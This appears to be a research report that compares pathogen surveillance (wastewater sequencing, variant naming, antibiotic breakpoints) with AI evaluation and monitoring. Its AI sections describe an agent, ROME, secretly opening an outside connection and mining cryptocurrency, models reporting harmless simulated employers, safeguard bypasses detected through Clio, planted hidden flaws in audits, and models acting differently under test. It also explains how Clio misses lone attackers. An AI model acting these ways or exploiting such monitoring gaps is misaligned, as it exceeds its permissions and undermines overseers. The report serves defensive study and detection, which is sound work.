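| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | Model E solved about 68% of Intercode and 11% of Cybench |
| Prompt | No significant effect overall |
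| One tool removed | No significant effect overall, but far more tokens used |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) raised | Model E got worse, Model F hardly changed |
| Token limit doubled | Almost no additional successes |

When the agents lacked a tool, they found a workaround. On Intercode, Model F used 120 times as many tokens when it lost direct access to Python, so it could have failed the test with a smaller token budget.

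Faulty test environments were a bigger worry. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Stronger models might have worked around these faults, but an evaluator who saw only the final score would have blamed the model.

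Seah and colleagues found that extra tokens stopped helping before one million, but AISI later found newer models still improving at 50 million. Both results can be right because the models differ. A standard token budget can become too small within a year, whereas a standard broth still works for bacteria after decades. Evaluators who keep the budget fixed for comparison will increasingly underestimate new models, but raising it requires retesting the old ones.

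Singapore and South Korea have since jointly tested whether agents can do ordinary office work without exposing sensitive information when nobody is attacking them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the test. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) note that people and automated judges can disagree because they interpret a task and its context differently. The institutes have to agree on a written rule for what counts as a leak, because better software won't settle that kind of disagreement.

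The network published its first shared guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but lets them adapt prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do. In that case, it recommends tuning the prompts on one set of questions and reporting results from another. It also warns that a model's capabilities may differ materially depending on which company serves it, because some companies compress its parameters or limit how much text it can read.

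The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to bypass safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Those tests are the most directly relevant to misuse. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will focus particularly on agents next.

### Forty-one benchmarks on one scale

Even standardised tests become too easy. When every new model scores near 100% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), evaluators switch to a harder one, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. The research organisation Epoch AI links results from different benchmarks with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 of them, according to its *Overview*.

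The method comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and fits them all together so that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the difference:

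| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point rise in ECI therefore adds 20 percentage points to a model's score on one benchmark and 47 on the other. The equation determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them.

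The index is good at showing trends that outlast any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, uses the same approach to make simple forecasts and detect sudden accelerations. A single scale is defensible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different subjects.

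But a correlation of 0.68 allows many exceptions. A model with average overall ability could be unusually good at designing viruses, with little effect on its ECI. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, so a rise from 130 to 140 is not necessarily the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. The index also describes only what models can do in tests, and doesn't account for safeguards, who has access, or what a criminal would need besides the model.

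The ECI is most useful as a trigger for further testing. If a new model scores well above the trend, evaluators have a reason to run dangerous-capability tests on it first. They shouldn't skip those tests just because a model's ECI is ordinary.

### A control strain, a blind panel and a breakpoint for AI

An open-weight model would make a good control strain. Every institute could download the same file, run it on the agreed tasks before testing anything new, and check that its score fell in the expected range. A low score would suggest faulty software or a broken test. The ECI's two reference models only fix the units of the scale, and nobody reruns them to check a laboratory's work.

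The network's guidance includes a weak version of the idea, in which evaluators compare early results with published scores on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. With five questions, a model whose true score had dropped from 80% to 60% would still get at least four right about a third of the time. A proper control run needs far more questions. It also needs several models of different strength, because testing with an old model that stops after a million tokens can't reveal a fault that appears only at 50 million. Institutes would have to add a new control model every year or so and run it alongside the old ones for a while.

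Blind panels could test both scoring and elicitation. To check scoring, an organiser could send every institute the same recorded agent sessions and compare their scores with those experts had agreed on beforehand. To check elicitation, it could send an unnamed model that developers had trained to show a certain skill only when prompted in a particular way, and see which institutes found the skill. The second test is harder to arrange but probably more valuable, since an evaluator who fails to bring out a skill has no other way of noticing the mistake. The organiser would have to keep the panels secret, because published ones soon end up in training data.

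The breakpoint is the hardest part to copy for AI. Committees set antibiotic breakpoints by comparing MICs with the outcomes of treated patients. AI developers set thresholds for danger, but nobody has hundreds of comparable cases linking test scores to serious harm. Trials that compare people working with and without a model come closest, but they measure success at a practice task rather than in a real attack.

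A threshold also has to specify the test method. Suppose a government restricted any model with a hacking horizon above two hours. The model that AISI tested had a horizon of 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours with 50 million, so the budget would determine whether it was restricted. The rule would have to state the budget, just as an antibiotic breakpoint assumes a standard broth.

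Regulators could handle this by adding a middle category, similar to EUCAST's new "I", for models that are dangerous only with a large budget. A rich state could already misuse such a model, but an ordinary criminal might not be able to afford to. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford to misuse the model even if the model itself hasn't changed, so regulators would need to review the category whenever prices fell substantially.

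Laboratories need the raw results to rescore old tests under a new threshold. A hospital that has kept old minimum inhibitory concentrations, for example, can apply a new breakpoint to them. Similarly, Seah and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt used, so they could calculate how the models would have scored under any smaller token limit. Finding the scores under a larger limit would require running the models again.

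Laboratories can thaw a frozen isolate years later and test it against a new drug. Evaluators can preserve an open-weight model even better because they can copy its file exactly, though they also need to keep the software that ran it. Retesting old models on new questions would help separate progress from gains caused by benchmark answers leaking into training data. If a new model beats an old one by 20 points on a public benchmark but by only 5 on equally hard unpublished questions, much of its lead on the public benchmark probably came from such leaks.

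Outsiders can retest a closed model only while its developer offers access. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but a stored model is of little use to an institute that isn't allowed to run it. Governments could negotiate permission to run a model before its developer withdraws it, while an institute can still run the old and new versions side by side.

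## Detecting threats that have no known signature

A standardised test of bacteria or AI models measures only what its designers chose. The PCR tests that most laboratories use to find viruses have the same limit. PCR copies one short, chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. *Metagenomics*, published by SecureBio, a non-profit that builds early-warning systems for pathogens, compares this to searching a document for a single word. PCR is fast and cheap, but it misses a virus that has lost the chosen stretch.

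Laboratories had prepared a PCR test for clade I mpox, a severe type of the virus, but a new branch, clade Ib, had lost the segment that the test detected. An outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the branch in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared that August.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for listed pathogens. Epidemiologists call this threat-agnostic detection because it doesn't require a prior description of the threat. In the summer of 2025, the WastewaterSCAN programme measured as much influenza A in sewage from Palo Alto, California, as at a winter peak, although few people were ill. PCR tests for five subtypes found none of them. Sequencing then identified an unusual subtype that the PCR tests didn't cover.

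### From sewage to a suspicious sequence

SecureBio's detection team, known until 2026 as the Nucleic Acid Observatory, applies the method to sewage from American cities. Laboratory staff filter out solids and most bacteria, extract the DNA and RNA, and convert the RNA to DNA so a sequencing machine can process it. The machine then sequences around a billion short fragments, called reads, from each sample.

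Hardly any of these reads come from viruses that infect people. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which fewer than 0.6% of reads matched any virus, even after filtering. Most of the viruses researchers can detect in sewage infect bacteria or plants. Software therefore sets aside everything it recognises as harmless and searches the rest in several ways.

The simplest search compares each read with the genomes of known pathogens. A new coronavirus would probably share enough of its genome with known coronaviruses for some reads to match.

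The software also searches for signs of engineering. Someone who modifies a virus usually starts from a known one, so the modified genome has a junction where the original genome meets the inserted material. The software flags any read that matches a virus at one end and something else at the other. The team tested this by adding particles with three different engineered genomes to raw sewage, and the software achieved 79% to 89% of the best possible result.

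A skilled attacker might avoid leaving recognisable junctions, but a virus has to spread to cause a pandemic. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021), the proposal that launched the observatory, suggested tracking how common every sequence is and looking for any that grow exponentially, which can be done without knowing what the virus is. If a virus doubles each week, its share of the reads grows sixteenfold in four weeks, while most bacteria in the sewer stay near their usual level.

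This search is difficult because there are so many sequences to watch. Five weekly counts can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so counts that vary only by chance will rise every week once in 120 times. Among 100 million stable sequences, that would cause more than 800,000 false alarms. Analysts can require steeper growth or wait for the same pattern in several cities, but the virus keeps spreading while they wait. Ordinary winter viruses also grow exponentially, so they can trigger alarms too. When the observatory described its methods to a biodefence conference, it had explored this kind of search but did not yet have enough data to run it routinely, so it had started with a simpler version that watches for known viruses becoming more common.

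This effort is mainly aimed at a virus that spreads long before it makes anyone noticeably ill, like a faster-spreading HIV. For other diseases the benefit is smaller. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) simulated outbreaks in a setting modelled on deployed troops. Environmental sampling detected a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2 sooner than wearable sensors or symptom reports did, but it lost much of that lead when the virus spread very fast or made most infected people ill.

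### How many reads it takes

If a pathogen makes up one in ten million reads, a billion reads contain about 100 from it:

1,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 100

The observatory's researchers estimate that SARS-CoV-2 accounts for roughly one in ten million sequencing reads from sewage when 1% of a city's people have caught it in the past week. The share is proportional to the number of infections, so at 0.01% a billion reads would contain one from the virus on average, and 37% of samples that size would contain none. People shed much less influenza into sewage, so its share is 10 to 100 times lower. Even when 1% of the city has just caught it, a billion reads would contain only one to ten from influenza. Sequencing a billion read pairs costs about $900 at list price.

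These figures vary widely between laboratories. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many people had each virus. With 1% of people newly infected in a week, a billion reads would have contained 240 from SARS-CoV-2 in one study and 0.4 in another. The researchers suspect that the variation comes from how laboratories prepare samples and from differences in the sewers, such as how much rainwater and bacterial growth dilute the human waste.

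They then estimated the yearly cost for a single site to collect 100 reads from a new virus before it had infected a given share of the population. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest result across the studies.

| Type of virus and method | Before 1% infected | Before 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
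| Like SARS-CoV-2, enriched | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

Norovirus infects the gut, so a lot of it ends up in sewage. Enrichment uses molecular probes to pull out about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing. This makes detection far cheaper, but it only works for viruses that match the probes, which is also the main weakness of PCR.

A better sample can raise the share of sequencing reads that come from human viruses, without a list of known viruses. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) compared pooled aircraft waste from Boston's airport with sewage from a nearby treatment plant. The share of reads from human viruses was typically 13 times as large in the aircraft waste, probably because the waste hadn't passed through miles of pipes lined with bacteria. If one person in 1,000 had COVID-19,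 sequencing enough to find the virus would cost about $1,000 with city sewage and $75 with aircraft waste. The comparison covers only four days. An aircraft sample also includes far fewer people, so it's more likely to miss a rare infection.

Nasal swabs have an even higher share of viral material. In a pool of swabs from 200 people, with 1% of the population newly infected, about one read in 5,000 would come from SARS-CoV-2, which is 2,000 times the share in sewage. But SecureBio's field workers collect about 30 swabs an hour in busy public places, so one team would need nearly seven hours to collect 200.

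### What the programmes have found

SecureBio and its partners sequence sewage through a network called CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) reports on 1,206 samples from 27 sites, which serve 13 million people. The network sequenced 1.2 trillion pairs of fragments between December 2023 and December 2025. At $900 per billion pairs, the sequencing would cost about $1.1 million, excluding staff, sampling and laboratory work. The levels of SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and another common respiratory virus tracked PCR and clinical data. The network also detected H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle, as well as West Nile virus and measles.

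By March 2026 the partners had detected measles 21 times, according to SecureBio (2026). The first detection came from a single known case in an area of more than a million people, which is surprisingly good. If measles appeared in sewage at the same rate as SARS-CoV-2, one case in a million would leave an average of 0.01 reads per billion. Either people with measles shed much more virus, or there were other cases, or the team was lucky. SecureBio has not yet checked how many outbreaks the network missed in the monitored areas. Its fastest measles warning reached local health officials seven days after sampling, and it hopes to cut this to five.

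The detection team thinks that about $10 million a year could pay for a system that finds a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 has caught it, but stresses that this estimate is uncertain. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed spending up to $100 million a year on a federal version.

Hospitals have an easier task because their samples come from people who are already ill. Their main obstacle is the patient's own DNA. King's College London's *Metagenomics testing* describes how scientists there use tiny beads to break open human cells and an enzyme to destroy the DNA that spills out. In an intensive care trial, the method found the cause of infection in 30% of patients where standard tests had not, and more than 90% of results came back the same day.

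The yield of sequencing depends heavily on which patients doctors test. *Seven-year performance of a clinical metagenomic next-generation sequencing test* (2024) reports that a San Francisco laboratory found an organism in 14.4% of 4,828 spinal fluid samples over seven years. Oxford researchers sequenced upper-airway swabs at £112 per sample and found only two plausible infections that other tests had missed.

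In hospitals, metagenomic sequencing has found some microbes that nobody would have thought to test for. The Pathologist's *Metagenomics Hits UK Clinical Practice* describes how doctors in London traced a patient's brain inflammation to OC43, a coronavirus that normally causes colds. Oxford Nanopore's *Pan-microbial pathogen detection in hours using metagenomic sequencing* reports a bird virus that caused respiratory failure in a patient with a weak immune system. Oxford Nanopore makes the sequencing machines, so it has a reason to choose striking cases.

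Britain is now connecting its hospitals into a surveillance system. In January 2025 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) launched mSCAPE, which collects anonymised pathogen data from laboratories that already use metagenomics for diagnosis. The system received 358 clinical samples in its first four weeks, and UKHSA also planned to test it with artificial sequences (UKHSA, 2025). The *Respiratory Metagenomics Expansion Programme* (Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust, 2026) puts the cost of extending the hospital test to 30 sites at £6.95 million over three years, or about £77,000 per site per year.

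None of these finds was a human pathogen new to science. They are good evidence that sequencing can find known organisms in unexpected places, but the case that sequencing would catch an unknown pathogen early still depends on models and on tests in which researchers added the sequences themselves.

### From an odd sequence to a confirmed threat

In 2013 researchers reported a new virus in Chinese patients with unexplained hepatitis. Another team then found the same virus in the silica columns that laboratories use to extract DNA, so it had come from the equipment and not the patients. Laboratories now run negative controls, which are samples without patient material, to catch such contamination. UKHSA's platform received 84 of these controls in its first four weeks.

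The observatory's engineering alarms have also had harmless explanations so far. One read that was part HIV and part something else came from a common laboratory tool made from HIV, which had probably contaminated the sample. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes an engineered cytomegalovirus that came from vaccine development near one of the sites. Both alarms correctly identified engineered sequences, but neither sequence was a threat, so detecting engineering is only a first step towards showing that there is one.

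An analyst who receives a flagged read first checks it against public databases and looks for overlapping fragments to reconstruct more of the genome. The analyst then checks whether the sequence also appears in the negative control, in a second sample or in another city. If it appears in a second sample or another city, a laboratory can design a PCR test for it and look for infected people. Finding them is harder with sewage than with hospital samples, because nobody knows which of a million residents to examine.

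Human reviewers were struggling to keep up with the flags, so SecureBio gave AI models the flagged reads, a search tool and written rules. The models now settle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the reviewers' work by about 80%. That saving is valuable only if the models rarely dismiss a real threat. SecureBio could check this by adding known engineered reads to the queue.

Health officials also need to know what to do with a warning. When WastewaterSCAN first found measles, officials asked whether it might be the weakened virus from the vaccine. The PCR test couldn't tell, so the officials called the finding "not actionable". Sequencing later answered that question elsewhere by matching the reads to circulating measles. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) argues that agencies should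 agree on their response plans while they build the detectors.

### Clustering conversations

AI developers have a similar need, because a classifier trained to catch malware requests finds only requests that resemble them. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that sorts conversations by topic without being given a list of topics. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Other software converts the summaries to numbers and groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, so analysts see a pattern such as "writing fake reviews" without seeing anyone's messages. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known topics with 94% accuracy.

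Anthropic's staff used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations, to find a network of accounts that produced search-engine spam from nearly identical prompts. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have passed them all. The staff also found that existing filters missed some harmful material when users asked for a translation, and wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat.

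Later systems use the same approach for other questions. One monitors models that operate a computer. It summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, which helps staff notice an operation such as a click farm, whose individual steps look innocent. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers also studied which values Claude expressed in several hundred thousand conversations. In a few small groups of conversations, Claude expressed "dominance" and "amorality", and the researchers concluded that these users had probably bypassed the model's safeguards. The study was meant to describe values, but it also produced a way to detect such bypasses.

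Clio's privacy rule, though, makes it discard a topic that only one attacker raises, whereas a single sequencing read from sewage can start an investigation. Anthropic partly gets around this by allowing a few authorised staff to trace safety-related groups back to accounts. A lone attacker whose summary resembles ordinary programming would still end up in a large, unremarkable group.

### Odd usage and open-ended audits

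Another way to find unlisted threats is to watch for unusual behaviour. Researchers training an AI agent called ROME on Alibaba's cloud learned from firewall alerts that their servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When they compared the times of the alerts with the training logs, they found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining, without being asked to do either. No safety test had covered this behaviour.

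The firewall had rules for mining traffic, so the detection wasn't fully threat-agnostic. It worked because the agent's new behaviour had a side effect that security engineers already knew from human criminals. The researchers had also kept detailed logs, which helped them trace the odd signal to its cause.

False alarms are a bigger problem on a public service with millions of users. Suppose 100 of 10 million accounts belong to people preparing attacks, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 accounts of innocent users, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts will belong to an attacker. A developer could have people review all the flagged accounts, but it couldn't reasonably ban them all.

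Open-ended audits are meant to find problems before users encounter them. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, in which one AI model improvises long conversations with the model under test, playing its users and tools. A third model then scores the transcripts. In a trial on 14 models, some tried to report their simulated employer for wrongdoing even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. In a less structured test, Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely, and they drifted into expressions of gratitude and spiritual bliss, which Anthropic had not trained them to do.

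Petri is only partly open-ended, because people write the opening instructions and the list of qualities that the judge scores. A behaviour that neither covers might appear in a transcript without raising any score. The instructions affect what an audit detects, much as the choice of probes affects what is detected in an enriched sewage sample.

Researchers can measure how much such audits miss by planting something for them to find, as SecureBio did with engineered viruses. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden flaw and gave it to automated investigators. A single investigation identified the flaw 13% of the time, and combining many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially since some models behave differently when they detect a test.

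### Whether AI leaves a universal trace

A single sequencer can detect almost any pathogen because almost all pathogens carry DNA or RNA (prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, are an exception). The sequence also identifies the organism, and infected people shed the genetic material involuntarily. Each kind of record that AI systems leave has some of these properties.

| Record | Which AI use leaves it | What it reveals | Who can read it |
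|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and tool logs | Use of hosted models | What the user asked for and what the model did | The company running the model, if its contracts let it keep the logs |
| Network traffic | Any use over the internet | Which computers communicated, when and how much | Internet providers, cloud companies and employers |
| Computing use | All of it | How hard the processors worked | Whoever owns the hardware |

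Conversation logs come closest to genetic sequences in what they reveal, and systems like Clio depend on them. But they don't cover open-weight models run on private computers, and some business customers pay to have the developer delete their conversations almost immediately.

Computing use is the only record every AI system leaves, but it reveals very little. A processor cloning a voice for a kidnapping scam looks much like one producing an audiobook. Very large training runs stand out because they occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so a cloud company could probably notice a customer training a powerful model. But it would learn nothing about the many kinds of misuse that need only a laptop. Network traffic may reveal little more, because encryption hides the content and a scam call may look the same as any other internet call.

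Outsiders have far less access to AI conversations than to sewage data. Anyone can download most of CASPER's data and search it again when a new virus appears. Sewage plants still have little to gain from publicity, though, and many want to review results before SecureBio publishes them. AI developers have more reason to be careful, because a conversation can contain someone's medical history or a company's source code. Outside researchers therefore see only the groups that a developer chooses to publish and can't search the conversations for something the developer overlooked.

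Companies that pass customers' requests to many different models could sample more widely. One of them, OpenRouter, reported in a December 2025 study of its traffic that role-play made up about half of the use of open-weight models, a share that no single developer could have measured. Such a company could run a system like Clio across competing models and share the results, provided its customers agreed. The results would still cover only people who chose to use its service.

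## Naming variants and ranking them by concern

After a laboratory finds an unfamiliar virus, scientists need to name it and health agencies need to decide how much attention it deserves. Epidemiologists do these separately. A lineage name shows which viruses the new one descends from, while a category such as "variant of concern" shows how worried an agency is. The agency can change the category without renaming the virus.

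### How to read KP.3.1

Most scientists name SARS-CoV-2 lineages with the Pango system. Under the rules in Pango (2021), a committee can name a group of viruses if its members share one ancestor and differ from their relatives by at least one clear genetic change, and if the group includes at least five good sequences. The group should normally also matter to epidemiologists, for example because it has reached a new country or is growing quickly.

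Each dot in a name means "descendant of", so B.1.1.7, the lineage that became known as Alpha, is the seventh named descendant of B.1.1. Long chains would soon become unreadable. Pango therefore allows only three numbers after the letters, and the next generation gets a new set of letters that stands for everything before it. MDU-PHL's *pango-watch*, a list that a public health laboratory keeps, gives the full name of KP.3.1 as B.1.1.529.2.86.1.1.11.1.3.1. Three abbreviations shorten it:

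| Letters | Stand for |
|---|---|
| BA | B.1.1.529, the original Omicron lineage |
| JN | BA.2.86.1 |
| KP | JN.1.11.1 |

In Pango names, a prefix that begins with X marks a recombinant, a virus that combines genetic material from two lineages. XFG, for example, combines LF.7 and LP.8.1.2, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. The name doesn't identify the parents, so Pango records them in a separate list. Nextstrain, another naming system, labels fewer, larger branches by year and letter, and calls XFG 25C.

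Pango also never reuses a withdrawn name, so a name in an old paper can't later refer to a different virus. Its main weakness is that it depends on people noticing and proposing new lineages. *A framework for automated scalable designation of viral pathogen lineages* (2024) warns that this can cause delays and regional or personal bias, and offers software that divides the family tree automatically.

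### Why WHO added Greek letters

In early 2021 the same variant was called B.1.1.7 in the Pango system, 20I/501Y.V1 in Nextstrain's and GRY in GISAID's. Most journalists called it the "UK variant". Konings, Perkins and colleagues (2021) explain why WHO disliked both kinds of name in *SARS-CoV-2 Variants of Interest and Concern naming scheme conducive for global discourse*. People mistyped the technical names, and a single wrong digit could refer to a different virus. Place names stigmatised countries and might discourage them from reporting variants. They were also often misleading, because a variant may emerge in a country that does little sequencing but first be detected in one that does a lot.

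WHO's experts considered numbering the variants with a prefix such as "V", but the results looked too much like the existing names. They also tried software that builds new words from syllables, but it couldn't easily produce enough that were short, pronounceable and not already the name of a person, place or company. In May 2021 they settled on Greek letters, and researchers kept using the Pango and Nextstrain names.

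In November 2021 WHO skipped the Greek letters Nu and Xi when it named the Omicron variant. It told reporters that "Nu" sounds like "new" and that "Xi" is a common surname, according to the South China Morning Post. Critics accused WHO of protecting China's president, Xi Jinping, as The Washington Times (2021) reported.

The neutral name also did little to protect South Africa from flight bans, because the governments that imposed them all knew which countries had reported the variant. UN Geneva's *COVID-19* (2021) quotes WHO's director-general as saying that Botswana and South Africa were "being penalized by others for doing the right thing". A neutral name can still keep a country out of the headlines for years afterwards.

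### Three levels of attention

WHO's *Updated working definitions and primary actions for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2023) defines categories of variants based partly on growth advantage, which is how much faster one variant's share of infections rises than that of its competitors.

| Category | What the variant must show | What WHO does | What countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under monitoring | Genetic changes that may matter and early signs of a growth advantage, with unclear effects | Tracks its spread | Inform WHO and publish sequences |
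| Of interest | Changes with known or predicted effects, and a growth advantage in more than one WHO region while cases also rise | Compares its risk with that of other variants | Also investigate cases and test the virus in laboratories |
| Of concern | All of the above, plus more severe disease, serious strain on health care or much weaker vaccine protection against severe disease | Coordinates more laboratory work and reviews its guidance | Also report the first cases under the International Health Regulations |

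To place a variant in the top category, WHO's advisers must have at least moderate confidence in one of those three harms. The lower categories allow exceptions to the growth requirement. A variant can be classed as "of interest" because of other signs of an emerging risk to public health. A variant with an unusually large number of important mutations can be placed under monitoring before anyone can estimate its growth, provided it's spreading locally in at least two countries within two to four weeks.

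Nearly all of these actions gather more information. No category obliges a government to close schools or stop flights, so WHO can raise a variant's rank on little evidence without doing much harm if it is wrong. It did this with Omicron, which it placed in the top category two days after South Africa's first report. At that point, it was still unclear how easily the variant spread, according to WHO's *Update on Omicron* (2021).

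The European agency ECDC uses the same three names but separates the strength of the evidence from the size of the expected effect. ECDC (2023) presents its criteria as a grid:

| | Under monitoring | Of interest | Of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that genetic changes affect the virus | Weak | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Predicted growth advantage in Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
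| Predicted effect on cases or other measures | Unclear | Possible | Likely |
| ECDC carries out a risk assessment | No | Yes | Yes |
| The assessment confirms a serious harm | Not applicable | No | Yes |

ECDC accepts a predicted growth advantage, whereas WHO's "variant of interest" category requires one that analysts have already seen in several regions. European planners can therefore act on a variant that has so far spread only outside Europe.

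### How the commonest variant came to rank low

Before March 2023, WHO's top category was much easier to enter. A variant could qualify by spreading more easily, causing worse disease or weakening tests, treatments or other defences, according to the definition quoted in *Epidemiology and Characteristics of SARS-CoV-2 Variants of Concern*. Omicron's descendants also inherited its rank. Omicron viruses had made up more than 98% of public sequences since February 2022, so almost every infection belonged to the top category, and the label no longer helped anyone choose which virus to study.

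On 15 March 2023, WHO began to rank Omicron's descendants separately and reserved the top category for major evolutionary steps that require major public health interventions (WHO, 2023). Only variants in that category would get Greek letters. Omicron itself became a "previously circulating" variant of concern. WHO stressed that the virus was still a threat and that it had made the changes to spot threats beyond the existing one.

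A variant can now be very common and still be ranked low, as XFG was. WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2025) reports that XFG typically made up 70% to 80% of sequences in most regions in December 2025. In May 2026 it was still the most common variant in the world, though its share was falling, and WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) still listed it as only "under monitoring".

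This makes sense if rank measures change. XFG and other recent descendants of JN.1, an earlier variant, differed by about a factor of two in how well antibodies neutralised them. The existing vaccine still raised antibodies against XFG, and in every WHO region a smaller share of tests was positive than at the same time in earlier years. Hospitals therefore had no reason to prepare differently for XFG. BA.3.2 was far less common and much less familiar to the immune system, but it had the same rank because its rise hadn't brought a substantial increase in illness.

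WHO can also lower a variant's rank. Kappa, a relative of Delta, was a variant of interest for five and a half months in 2021, according to dates compiled by Memorial Sloan Kettering. WHO reports its confidence alongside its judgment. CIDRAP's *Global health officials eye spread of new COVID variant* reports that PJ.2.1, a newer variant under monitoring, grew from 1.4% of American samples in August 2026 to 13.8% in October. WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring* rates the additional risk from PJ.2.1 as low, "with low confidence". WHO didn't yet have enough clinical data to compare the variant's severity.

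### What counts as one AI model?

AI developers name their own models, but the names reflect products more than descent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A monitor ranking models by danger would still need to list them separately, because Mythos users can get help that Fable's safeguards block.

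The lineage name should refer to the model's parameters, and the rank should apply to a particular combination of parameters, safeguards and access. If thieves copied the parameters, the lineage would stay the same, but the rank should rise at once because the controls on the company's website wouldn't apply to the stolen copy.

Copies of open-weight models are more like viruses. When someone downloads a model and trains it further (fine-tuning), the result has one clear parent, and a Pango-style dot would describe it well. People also merge models by averaging their parameters, which would call for an X. Distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's answers, is harder to classify. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen and then learned from the output of DeepSeek's R1. The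 name includes both parents. A developer could hide the second parent by leaving it out of the name, and comparing the new model's parameters with Qwen's would reveal only the first.

A virologist can check a claimed ancestor because related viruses have similar sequences. A checksum, a short code calculated from a model's file, identifies exact copies but cannot show whether two different models are related, because changing one parameter produces an unrelated code. Researchers can compare the parameters of open-weight models directly. For closed models they have to rely on the developer, so a naming system would need a register in which companies declared what each model was built from.

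Such a register should not include every fine-tuned model, because hobbyists upload enormous numbers of them and most have few users. It could use a threshold like Pango's, which requires five sequences and some sign of importance. For example, it could name a copy only after several unconnected groups have adopted it, or after someone has removed its safeguards.

Misuse techniques need names of their own, because criminals can carry a technique from one model to another. Security analysts already catalogue techniques in ATT&CK, where T1566 is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get access to a victim's systems, and T1566.004 is phishing by voice. The dot marks a subtype rather than a descendant. This suits analysts who have to recognise and block an attack, but to tell whether one gang had copied its script from another, they would need dated examples, as virologists do.

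### How developers rank their own models

Three leading developers publish thresholds meant to show when a model has become dangerous enough to need more protection. Anthropic sets out its rules in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI does so in the *Preparedness Framework*. The Google DeepMind column follows the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

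| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four, covering known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research | "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research, among others |
| Who decides | The company, with outside review of some risk reports | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company's own governance bodies |
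| Evidence | A written argument about risk, with no fixed list of tests | Capability tests and expert judgment | Early-warning tests that raise an alert before a model reaches the level |
| Required action | Safeguards that vary by threshold, and published risk reports | Safeguards before release for High, and during development too for Critical | A response plan, and a safety argument before release |
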